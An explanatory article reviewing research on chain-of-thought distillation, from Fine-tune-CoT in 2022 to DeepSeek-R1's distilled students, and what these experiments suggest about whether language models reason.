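# Whether Large Language Models Can Reason: The Evidence from Chain-of-Thought Distillation

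## What the dispute is about and how one model teaches another

Chain-of-thought distillation trains a small language model, the student, on worked solutions written by a larger one, the teacher. Developers use the method mainly because small models are cheap to run. Researchers also use it to study the disputed question of whether language models reason or only produce text that looks like reasoning.

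In an early study, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) trained a student model on step-by-step solutions written by a teacher model about 26 times its size. The student's score on MultiArith, a test of arithmetic word problems, rose from 5% to 33%. The test problems were not in the training data, so the student cannot have been reciting answers. But it was trained only to predict the teacher's next word, and two thirds of its answers were still wrong. It could have learned to reason a little, or it could have learned to copy the teacher's style, which may be enough to solve the easier problems, and the score is consistent with either explanation.

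The dispute is about whether large language models reach their answers by reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that both sides accept that the best models can solve hard problems, such as the famous open problem in mathematics that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. The article defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. Models now write pages of what look like such steps. Skeptics liken this text to mumbling that jogs the memory, while defenders take it more or less at face value.

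### Language models and their training

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character such as a digit. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer text. Everything the model has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Ho and colleagues' student model had 6.7 billion parameters, and its teacher had 175 billion.

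*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains the stages of training for general readers. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are example texts, and the model learns to predict them token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model instead tries problems, and a checker rewards it when the answer is right. Below, "base model" means the model before whichever reasoning training is under study.

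A chain of thought is text in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and a trace is one particular chain of thought. (Early papers say "rationale.")

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. This makes long addition hard, because the first digit of a sum can depend on carries from the far right, and a model that must answer at once has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed models' poor performance on such tasks partly to this limit, and trained models to write intermediate steps in what they called a scratchpad. Their training text for 29 + 57 records that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, before giving the answer, 86. The model can write as many lines as the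 problem needs and read earlier lines back. Nye and colleagues trained on numbers of up to eight digits and tested on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while models with one improved with size.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11, but they first included the steps showing that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, eight such examples raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%.

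They also tested two more mundane explanations. One was that any extra tokens would help by giving the model more computing time, but when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, it did about as well as with no steps. The other was that the steps only call up relevant knowledge, but steps written after the answer did not help either. The test with dots now looks less decisive, because researchers at New York University reported in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine, that strings of dots could serve in place of readable steps.

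Chain-of-thought prompting failed on small models. They wrote chains that Wei and colleagues describe as "fluent but illogical," and often scored lower than when they answered directly. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. Distillation was meant to close this gap between small and large models.

Large models turned out not to need the examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added one sentence to the prompt, "Let's think step by step," and used a second prompt to collect the answer. On MultiArith, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K it roughly quadrupled, from 10.4% to 40.7%. It improved little or not at all on simple one-step sums and commonsense questions, which makes sense if the benefit comes from splitting up a long problem. Kojima and colleagues took the result as a hint that the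 model already had abilities nobody had drawn out.

Developers then trained models to write the steps instead of asking for them in the prompt. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering, and the first prominent one was OpenAI's o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. o1's accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time spent on each problem.

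OpenAI also decided not to show users the raw traces, partly for competitive reasons, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since adopted the same policy. Outsiders can distill only from traces they can read, so much of the research depends on open models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used its traces to train smaller student models.

### The lesson and the loss

The basic procedure has changed little since 2022. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe it much as Ho and colleagues did:

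1. Researchers give the teacher questions with known answers, and the teacher writes a trace and an answer for each.
2. They discard every example in which the teacher's final answer is wrong.
3. They fine-tune the student on the rest, so that it learns to produce the trace and then the answer when it sees the question.

The filter checks only the final answer, so a trace would pass even if it said that two cans of three balls hold seven balls and that 5 + 7 = 11. This is probably rare with word problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that ended in a correct answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. Ho and colleagues warn that the problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, since a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time, whatever steps come before it.

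The training itself minimizes a quantity known as the loss. For a question $x$, a teacher's trace $r$ and an answer $a$, it is the negative log-likelihood of trace and answer given the question, added up over the data set $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,r,a)\in D} \log P_\theta(r,a \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters and $P_\theta$ for the probability that the student assigns. Since a language model works one token at a time, each term splits into a sum. If $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the trace followed by those of the answer, then

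$$-\log P_\theta(r,a \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. Suppose the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9. That token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training nudges the parameters to make the total smaller, so the student comes to expect the tokens that the teacher wrote.

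The formula uses only the teacher's text. Including the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the tokens it did not choose would provide more information, but Kajitsuka and colleagues note that companies often keep these probabilities private and that different families of models split text into different tokens.

Every token counts the same in this sum. *VCORE* (2025) defends this equal weighting as a natural default because the plain average gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. But equal weighting also treats each token as equally informative and reliable, which is plainly false in a worked solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) identifies the tokens that matter by swapping them one at a time. Replacing "calculate" with "determine" leaves the answer correct, while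 some other swaps make it wrong. Only a small fraction of tokens are decisive. *Skip-Thinking* (2025) warns that the tokens carrying the logic of a step are so outnumbered that the student may understand the step only superficially. The answer can also be outnumbered. If the trace has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 10, the answer makes up about 1% of the terms. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) averages the trace and the answer separately and gives each half the weight, after a companion study found that balancing them improved results.

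The formula also doesn't measure whether a step is valid. If the trace miscounts two cans of three balls as seven balls, the loss goes down when the student gives "seven" more probability, exactly as it would for "six" in a correct trace. Researchers can therefore use the same method to train on wrong solutions, as *Shape of Thought* (2025) did on purpose. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a little stricter because the checker rejects wrong answers, but a checker that tests only the answer doesn't check the steps, and neither does the filter.

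The loss determines what training rewards but not how the student earns the reward, so it does not show that the student can only be imitating. Predicting the right number after "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each is" across thousands of problems with different numbers is hard to do well without a mechanism inside the network that multiplies. Experiments are needed to tell whether students learn such a mechanism or rely on shallower cues.

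### Four tests of reasoning

People disagree about whether models reason partly because they often mean different things by reasoning. Some mean performance, which is solving problems that take several steps. Others mean generalization, which is applying the method to unfamiliar cases. Researchers usually test generalization out of distribution, on problems that differ from the training examples in a way the experimenter can specify, such as Nye and colleagues' longer numbers.

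Dependence is the requirement that a model's answer rely on its written steps. An experimenter can test it by altering or deleting steps and checking whether the answer changes. Dependence is easily confused with faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats faithfulness as a question of how accurate an explanation is. An answer can depend on steps that don't reflect the computation. For example, if a model needs to write a row of dots to get a sum right, its answer depends on the dots, but they don't show how it did the sum.

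Human likeness, the last and most demanding of the four, requires the model to work as people do. It is also arguably the least relevant to whether the answers are reliable. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in the 1990s, for example, won by brute-force search, a method Kasparov did not use.

A toy task in Wei and colleagues' paper shows that a model can perform well on problems like its examples but generalize poorly to longer ones. The model has to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn." The examples in the prompt all had two words. The PaLM model with 62 billion parameters was right about 85% of the time on new two-word names, but only 13.4% of the time on four-word names. Longer names have more letters to get wrong, but if errors on each letter were independent, 85% on two words would imply about 72% on four. So the model was not simply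 running the same procedure for longer. The 540-billion-parameter version scored about 99% on two words and 63% on four, which suggests that generalization is a matter of degree and can change with model size.

### Why researchers study reasoning by teaching it

Nobody can fully inspect a large model's pre-training data, so when the model solves a problem, it is very hard to rule out that the data contained something close to the solution. Distillation can provide clearer evidence than observing a finished model because the training data is much smaller, and experimenters can read and control it. They can keep the questions and answers fixed and change only the reasoning steps, by shuffling them, falsifying the numbers or leaving the steps out. If two student models start from the same model and differ only in their distillation data, then a difference in their scores that holds up over repeated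 runs comes from that data.

However, the student has already been pre-trained, so distillation may draw out an existing ability instead of adding a new one. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models from scratch.

A student's failure is harder to interpret than its success. Kajitsuka and colleagues took an existing set of distillation experiments in mathematics and added the students' scores before distillation, which the original had left out. In most configurations, distillation had made the student worse. They don't settle on a cause, but the student may have forgotten things it knew, or the teacher's traces may have been poorer than the student's earlier training data. Most students did improve on a different set of tasks, chosen because the teachers were far ahead of the students. A student can also learn less from a much stronger teacher than from a modest one, a finding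 known as the capacity gap. A student may therefore fail on long problems because it is too small or badly trained, while its teacher may solve the same problems easily.

A student model's success doesn't prove that its teacher reasons, since even a textbook can teach algebra without reasoning. Most of these experiments also use small open models, and the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine, including skeptics, conceded that failures in those models may not carry over to the newest systems.

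## The first experiments in teaching small models to reason

In 2022 the common view was that step-by-step reasoning appeared only in very large models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed it among dozens of emergent abilities, meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Performance on an emergent ability stays near chance until models reach a certain size and then rises steeply, so the rise can't be predicted from the results of small models. They put the threshold for chain-of-thought prompting on math word problems at 68 billion parameters in Google's LaMDA models. Wei and colleagues had found that small models failed even on toy tasks where the examples in the prompt showed every step and the model only had to repeat them with new names.

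One entry on the same list should have raised doubts about the 68-billion-parameter threshold. Writing out the steps of eight-digit addition began to help at only 40 million parameters, about 1,700 times fewer. Addition is easier than word problems, but Nye and colleagues had also trained their models to write the steps, whereas the 68-billion threshold came from models that had only seen a few examples in a prompt. Around the end of 2022, several groups tried training models to write out the steps of word problems.

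### Fine-tune-CoT

Ho and colleagues' method, Fine-tune-CoT, follows the basic procedure. A version of GPT-3 generated reasoning traces as the teacher, and the researchers fine-tuned the student on those that reached the correct answer. They prompted the teacher with only the question and "Let's think step by step," so nobody had to write worked examples. For example, given the question "A coin is heads up. Ana flips it. Ben does not. Is it still heads up?", the student would learn to continue with "Ana flipped the coin, so it is now tails up. Ben did not flip it, so it stays tails up," followed by an arrow and the answer, "no." For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on answers alone, so it learned to write "no" straight after the question.

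They tested the method on 12 tasks. Six are arithmetic, ranging from SingleEq, where a typical problem involves adding 44 new walnut trees to a park that has 33, to GSM8K, where a man's salary goes in turn to rent, fuel, charity and his family. Two are symbolic tasks, which involve joining the last letters of names and keeping track of a coin. Two test common sense. CommonsenseQA is multiple choice, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. The last two are Date Understanding ("Tomorrow is 11/12/2019. What is the date one year ago from today?") and Tracking Shuffled Objects, in which three people swap balls and the model must work out who ends up with which ball.

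The table shows the percentage of test questions that the 6.7-billion-parameter student answered correctly, along with the teacher's score.

| Task | Prompted for steps | Trained on answers | Trained on one trace per question | Trained on many traces | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 1.3 | 24.3 | 20.4 | 24.3 | 82.2 |
| AddSub | 2.5 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 31.1 | 79.0 |
| MultiArith | 5.0 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 78.9 |
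| GSM8K | 2.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 | – | 40.3 |
| AQuA | 21.3 | 15.4 | 24.0 | – | 34.3 |
| SVAMP | 1.3 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 | 64.7 |
| Date Understanding | 15.3 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 31.1 | 33.8 | 64.4 | 73.3 | 50.2 |
| Last letters | 0.0 | 32.7 | 52.7 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| Coin flips | 46.7 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 76.2 | 56.8 | – | 61.8 |
| StrategyQA | 51.1 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 53.6 |

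With prompting alone, the student did about as well as guessing on the tasks with fixed choices and got almost nothing right on the others. Training on traces helped most clearly on MultiArith, where the student solved 60 of the 180 test problems, compared with 27 after training on answers alone and 9 with prompting. On GSM8K, it solved 89 of 1,319 problems after training on traces and 81 after training on answers alone, a gain too small to mean much.

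Training on answers alone beat training on reasoning steps on five of the 12 tasks, and on CommonsenseQA it won by almost 20 points. A student that writes out steps has more chances to go wrong. The student set up the walnut tree problem correctly but miscalculated the total as 83. Ho and colleagues found that most errors on SingleEq and AddSub were arithmetic mistakes like this rather than bad reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, many traces that led to an answer marked wrong were logical enough, and the official answer was debatable.

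Sampling more traces was an easy way to improve the students. Most of these problems have more than one route to the answer, so Ho and colleagues had the teacher solve each MultiArith and SVAMP problem 64 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and trained on every trace that ended correctly. They call this diverse reasoning. MultiArith still had only 420 training questions, but the student's score rose from 33.3% to 53.3%. On SVAMP and AddSub, the extra traces moved it ahead of the student trained on answers. (They used eight traces per question on most other tasks and skipped the three largest data sets because of the cost.)

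With the extra traces, the student also outscored its teacher on Date Understanding and last letters, as it already had on coin flips and shuffled objects. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the teacher answered without practice while the student had trained on hundreds of similar questions. And even the student trained only on answers, which wrote no reasoning steps, beat the teacher on both commonsense tasks.

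### Faulty traces and shared templates

The filter on final answers let through many bad traces. Ho and colleagues read the 170 Date Understanding traces that had passed it and found wrong or misleading steps in 27.6% of them. A student trained on all 170 scored 60.4%, compared with 55.0% for one trained on only the 123 good traces and 50.5% for one trained on 123 chosen at random. The student thus did better with good traces than with the same number of mixed ones, but best with the full set. Each score differs from the next by only five or six questions out of 111, though a smaller student's scores fell in the same order. Later experiments damaged traces on purpose.

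The students also reached right answers through wrong steps. One question gave Jane's birthday as the last day of February 2000 and asked for the date a month before she turned 16. The student put her birthday on February 28, although 2016 was a leap year, and counted back to January 28. That date was not among the choices, so it picked January 29, which was correct. In the GSM8K problem about the salary, the student calculated a quarter of $6,000 as $300, then changed a payment of $700 to $350 in the last line, which happened to be the right answer. Ho and colleagues judged that the correct answers on GSM8K were usually luck, which suggests that even the 6.75% score overstates how well the students reasoned.

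Many of the data sets also contain groups of questions that share a template, with only the names and numbers changed. If questions from the same group appear in both the training set and the test set, the student can match the pattern without working anything out. To check this, Ho and colleagues sorted the questions in two data sets by template and put each group entirely in one set or the other. The student's score fell from 34.4% to 21.4% on MultiArith and from 60.4% to 49.1% on Date Understanding. A good part of the original gain therefore came from familiar templates, but not all of it, because even the reduced scores are higher than those of the student trained on answers, which had the benefit of the overlap.

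GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA were the only data sets without shared templates, and training on one trace per question did not clearly beat training on answers for any of them. This may be a coincidence, since GSM8K was too hard for every student model and the other two depend heavily on knowledge. Still, every large gain in this study came from a data set with templates.

The advantage of traces also depended on the type of student. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiments with T5, a family of open models from Google. T5 models with 60 to 700 million parameters scored about 80% on Date Understanding, better than the teacher, whether they trained on traces or on answers alone. Ho and colleagues suggest that writing a trace may help GPT-3 by repeating the key information. When GPT-3 processes a word in the question, it can use only the words before it, while T5 can use the whole question.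 The T5 scores are somewhat inflated, because Ho and colleagues reported the best test result from 20 rounds of training. But if a model with 60 million parameters can get about 80% without writing any steps, Date Understanding is probably not a good test of multi-step reasoning.

### Larger students and more traces

In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) got a much clearer gain on GSM8K. Their student was T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, and their main teacher was PaLM. Accuracy was 8.11% after training on answers alone and 21.99% after training on traces, even though the filter had cut the number of training questions from 6,725 to 5,337. Training on a fifth of the traces gave 11.2%, which beat training on the full set of answers. GSM8K problems don't share templates, so this is better evidence that students learned something from the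 steps than the MultiArith result was.

Magister and colleagues also showed the teacher the right answer before it wrote its trace, which raised the share of GSM8K problems it finished correctly from 60% to 79%. When they compared a sample of traces, they found that most of the improvement came from the teacher fixing a missing or wrong step, rather than writing the same bad trace and copying the answer onto the end.

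Their most informative test used a calculator. A program went through the student's text, recomputed each equation and carried the result forward, so if the student had written "5 + 5 = 11" and then doubled the 11, the program would double 10 instead. The student's GSM8K score rose from 22.0% to 38.2%, while PaLM's rose by less than two points. So on about one GSM8K problem in six, the student had chosen the right operations and made only arithmetic errors. A student that had copied just the look of a solution would not gain much from a calculator, because its equations would be wrong. On MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, the student reached 88.2% with the calculator, not far below PaLM's 93.7%.

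The same student generalized badly to longer problems. After training on two-word names, it scored 0% at joining the last letters of three or four words. PaLM, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 94.8% on three words and 63.0% on four. Results on coin flips were mixed. After training on two flips, the student that learned from traces scored 86.7% on three flips, and the student that learned from answers scored 13.1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so that student had apparently learned a systematically wrong rule. On four flips, the student that learned from traces scored 70.5%, slightly below the other's 73.8%.

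Commonsense questions gave weaker results again. In their text, Magister and colleagues report an improvement on StrategyQA from 68.1% to 72.0%, but in their table the 72.0% comes from a student trained on steps written by people. The student trained on PaLM's traces got 67.2%, slightly worse than a student trained on answers alone.

Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, had more success with this kind of question, using a smaller student. The student was OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and they sampled 30 traces per question from GPT-3 to train it. Before training, it did no better than guessing. After training on the traces, it scored 67.0% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 63.0% after training on answers alone. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the scores were 67.0% and 60.2%. On QuaRel, which has questions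 such as whether carpet or ice is rougher, the gap was widest, at 83.8% against 59.0%.

The number of traces per question mattered a lot. With one trace, the OpenBookQA score was 50.0%, well below the score from training on answers. Li and colleagues also tried keeping only five of the 30 traces, either the most varied or those the teacher gave the highest probability. Five picked at random often worked about as well, and no set of five came close to all 30. Using 50 instead of 30 made little difference.

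They also looked at whether training on traces made students more robust. They trained models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then tested them on reviews that people had edited slightly to change the right answer. On the original reviews, the model trained on answers scored 96.1% and the model trained on traces scored 95.5%. On the edited reviews, the model trained on answers fell to 81.6%, while the model trained on traces got 92.0%. This is evidence that training on traces helps students generalize, since the edits were designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. But judging a film review hardly takes several steps, so the result is little evidence of whether students can apply a long procedure to new cases.

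### What specialization costs

These experiments mostly trained and tested a student on the same task. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) measured how such training affected the student's other abilities. Their students were FlanT5 models, which are T5 models that Google had further trained to follow instructions. The researchers sampled 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K training questions and kept 130,000 traces after filtering.

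The 11-billion-parameter student improved from 16.1% to 27.1% on GSM8K. Fu and colleagues also tested it on three sets of word problems it had not trained on, which they describe as out of distribution. Its score rose from 51.7% to 63.0% on MultiArith, barely changed on ASDiv, and fell by four points on SVAMP. Smaller students improved on all three. The change in distribution was mild, since all the sets contain primary-school arithmetic. Fu and colleagues' example of the difference is that problems in one set might involve adding apples and bananas, while those in another involve adding dogs and cats.

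Training on mathematics sharply reduced the same student's scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 difficult tasks. Its score with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 41.8% to 0.0%, and its score when it answered directly fell from 47.4% to 19.6%. The chain-of-thought score had already collapsed by the first check, early in training, before most of the gain in mathematics. In Fu and colleagues' explanation, a small model has limited capacity, and specialization moves that capacity from general abilities to the target task.

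That may be right about the direct answers, but a score of zero probably overstates the loss of reasoning. Some of the tasks offer a fixed choice of answers, so even a model that guessed would get some right. More likely, the student had stopped giving answers in the form the test required. Li and colleagues saw this in one of their comparison models, which scored 0% on an unfamiliar task because its answers were not among the options. Either way, what these students learned was much more tied to a format and a subject than what a person learns from word problems, since a person who learns to solve them can still answer other kinds of question.

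### Copying the style of an answer

A student can also write a convincing trace without being good at solving the problem. Li and colleagues removed the final answers from traces on 900 questions and asked crowdworkers which of two traces was better. The workers preferred the distilled student's traces to those of the same model before distillation 59% of the time. They had no clear preference between the student's traces and those of a GPT-3 model about 100 times its size, although the larger model was more accurate on most tasks. Li and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that an answer comes from the process the trace describes. They saw many traces that looked promising until the last few tokens, which gave a wrong answer.

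Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found the same gap on a larger scale. At the time, several groups were training open models on ChatGPT's output and reporting that they had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens from a broad mixture of public ChatGPT conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic subjects, the models did little or no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

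The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, the best imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without expertise could easily miss such errors.

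This result does not justify dismissing distillation in general, though it is often used that way. The training data were conversations on all kinds of topics, with no check that the answers were right, and few were worked solutions to a particular kind of problem. Gudibande and colleagues also tried narrow imitation, using 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 17 on that test. Training on the broad mixture lowered its score to 10, while training on the narrow data raised it to 22. ChatGPT scored 31. Narrow training therefore worked here too, much as it had for Ho and colleagues.

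Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it learned in pre-training, and that starting from a better base model improves results more than adding imitation data. This is convincing for factual questions, because practising ChatGPT's style doesn't teach a model who sang a particular song. It is less obvious for procedures, which a student might learn from examples. The calculator test is the best evidence from this period that students learned some of the content of a solution. In all of these studies, though, how well a trace reads is a poor guide to whether it is right.

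### Whether reasoning emerges with scale

The claim about emergence concerned what models can do from a prompt, and Ho and colleagues had used fine-tuning, so they do not conclude that the small students refuted it. Their own student still failed when they only prompted it. They think small models can learn to reason within a limited domain, but that this may not extend to problems that need broad knowledge. Wei, Tay and colleagues had also allowed for such results, writing that the threshold for an ability is not fixed and that better data might lower it.

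Fu and colleagues made the bolder suggestion that chain-of-thought reasoning "might not be an emergent ability" at all. Before training, the plain T5 models with 250 million, 760 million and 3 billion parameters scored 1.8%, 0.9% and 0.7% on GSM8K, so size made no difference or even hurt slightly. After training on traces, they scored 14.2%, 16.2% and 20.6%, and Fu and colleagues based their suggestion on this steady rise with size. But because the rise came from trained models, it shows that small models had more potential than prompting revealed, not that the jump in prompted scores was an illusion.

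Schaeffer and colleagues also objected in 2023 that emergence, the jump itself, is an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem with probability $p^8$, which is 0.4% at $p = 0.5$, 17% at 0.8, and 66% at 0.95. A model that improves smoothly at single steps will therefore appear to go from useless to competent quite suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered this and thought it was only part of the explanation, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is not a long chain of steps.

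Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, offer what is probably the best way to reconcile these findings. (Snell and Wallace had both worked on the study of ChatGPT imitators.) They ranked models by pre-training loss $L$, which is lower for models that predict text better, and described performance on a task with a bent line:

$$\text{Performance} = A\max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

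Here $B$ is roughly the score from guessing and $E$ is the threshold. A model's score stays at $B$ until its loss falls below $E$, then rises at a rate set by $A$. Snell and colleagues fitted this line to many training checkpoints of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fine-tuning moved the threshold so that weaker models crossed it, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. The bend remained after fine-tuning. It also remained when they measured the probability of the right answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA instead of all-or-nothing accuracy, which is evidence that the scoring method isn't the whole explanation.

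On this account, the first distillation experiments lowered the threshold but did not remove it. Fu and colleagues may have seen a steady rise because all the students they trained were already past the bend. The 2022 claim was wrong in its strong reading, that small models cannot solve multi-step problems, but it still held in the narrower sense that models of the time had to be very large to solve them from a prompt alone. These first students still performed poorly, with a best GSM8K score of about 27% without a calculator. Later small models did much better, and training on the long traces of reasoning models brought further gains.

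## Teaching with the long traces of reasoning models

The student models of 2022 and 2023 learned from traces a few lines long. In 2025, researchers gained teacher models whose traces run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and changes of plan. The best-documented is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A first account appeared in January 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1*, and Nature published it that September as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

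### Where the long traces came from

Guo and colleagues started with a base model of 671 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without first showing it any worked solutions. They called the result R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program rewarded those with the right answer in the right format. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the attempt's advantage is

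$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

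As R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, its traces grew longer, and words such as "mistake," "check" and "however" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000 of about 10,000. In one trace, the model stops partway through an equation, writes that it has had "an aha moment," and starts over.

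Reinforcement learning may not have created these habits. According to the paper's supplement, the base model's pre-training data included many reasoning traces, along with web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. R1's chatty tone was also partly a design choice. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of examples in a conversational style. R1's "hmm" and "okay" are therefore poor evidence that it works the way people do.

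### The R1 students

To make the students' training data, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each question from a partly trained R1 and kept the correct ones. It also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing and translation, for a total of 804,745. Of these, 395,285 were in mathematics, averaging about 6,100 tokens each, and 211,129 were in programming.

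One published example is a problem about when the minimum of a certain sum of square roots is a whole number. The trace starts with a picture of the sum as a staircase, then switches to calculus and reduces the problem to finding a whole number $n$ that makes $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$ whole. After a comment that this "seems too simplified," the trace goes back over the steps and factors 289 to get $n = 12$. Before the answer, there is a check that $12^4 + 289 = 145^2$. A student model trained on such text practices predicting checks and recoveries as well as solutions.

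DeepSeek trained six students, four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two on Meta's Llama models. It used only supervised fine-tuning, with two or three passes through the data. The table gives the students' scores in percent on the 2024 AIME, MATH-500 (500 competition problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
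|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
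| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at mathematics but clearly lost to it at science and programming, so its gains were still narrow. It did far better than Ho and colleagues' student, which had solved 7% of much easier problems, but long traces don't explain all of the improvement, because the two smallest Qwen students came from base models that Alibaba had already specialized in mathematics.

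These scores are useful for comparing methods, but they no longer show what small models can do. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites a later student with 8 billion parameters, distilled from an updated R1, that scored 86% on the same AIME, higher than the original teacher. By June 2026, the lab had also retired the Qwen3 models used in its experiments from its training service and moved its recipes to a newer generation.

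### Distillation against reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning produced the teacher's ability, a small model might learn the same way without a teacher. DeepSeek tested this by training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. This model scored 47.0% on the AIME, while the distilled student built on the same base scored 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%. On MATH-500 both models scored above 90%, and the gap was under three points.

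DeepSeek argues that small models need enormous computing power to discover good reasoning by themselves, and may never catch up with distillation. In its early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME and started repeating themselves as their responses got longer. One possible reason, given the formula for the advantage, is that a weak model fails all 16 attempts at many hard questions and so learns nothing from them, whereas distillation gives it a working solution.

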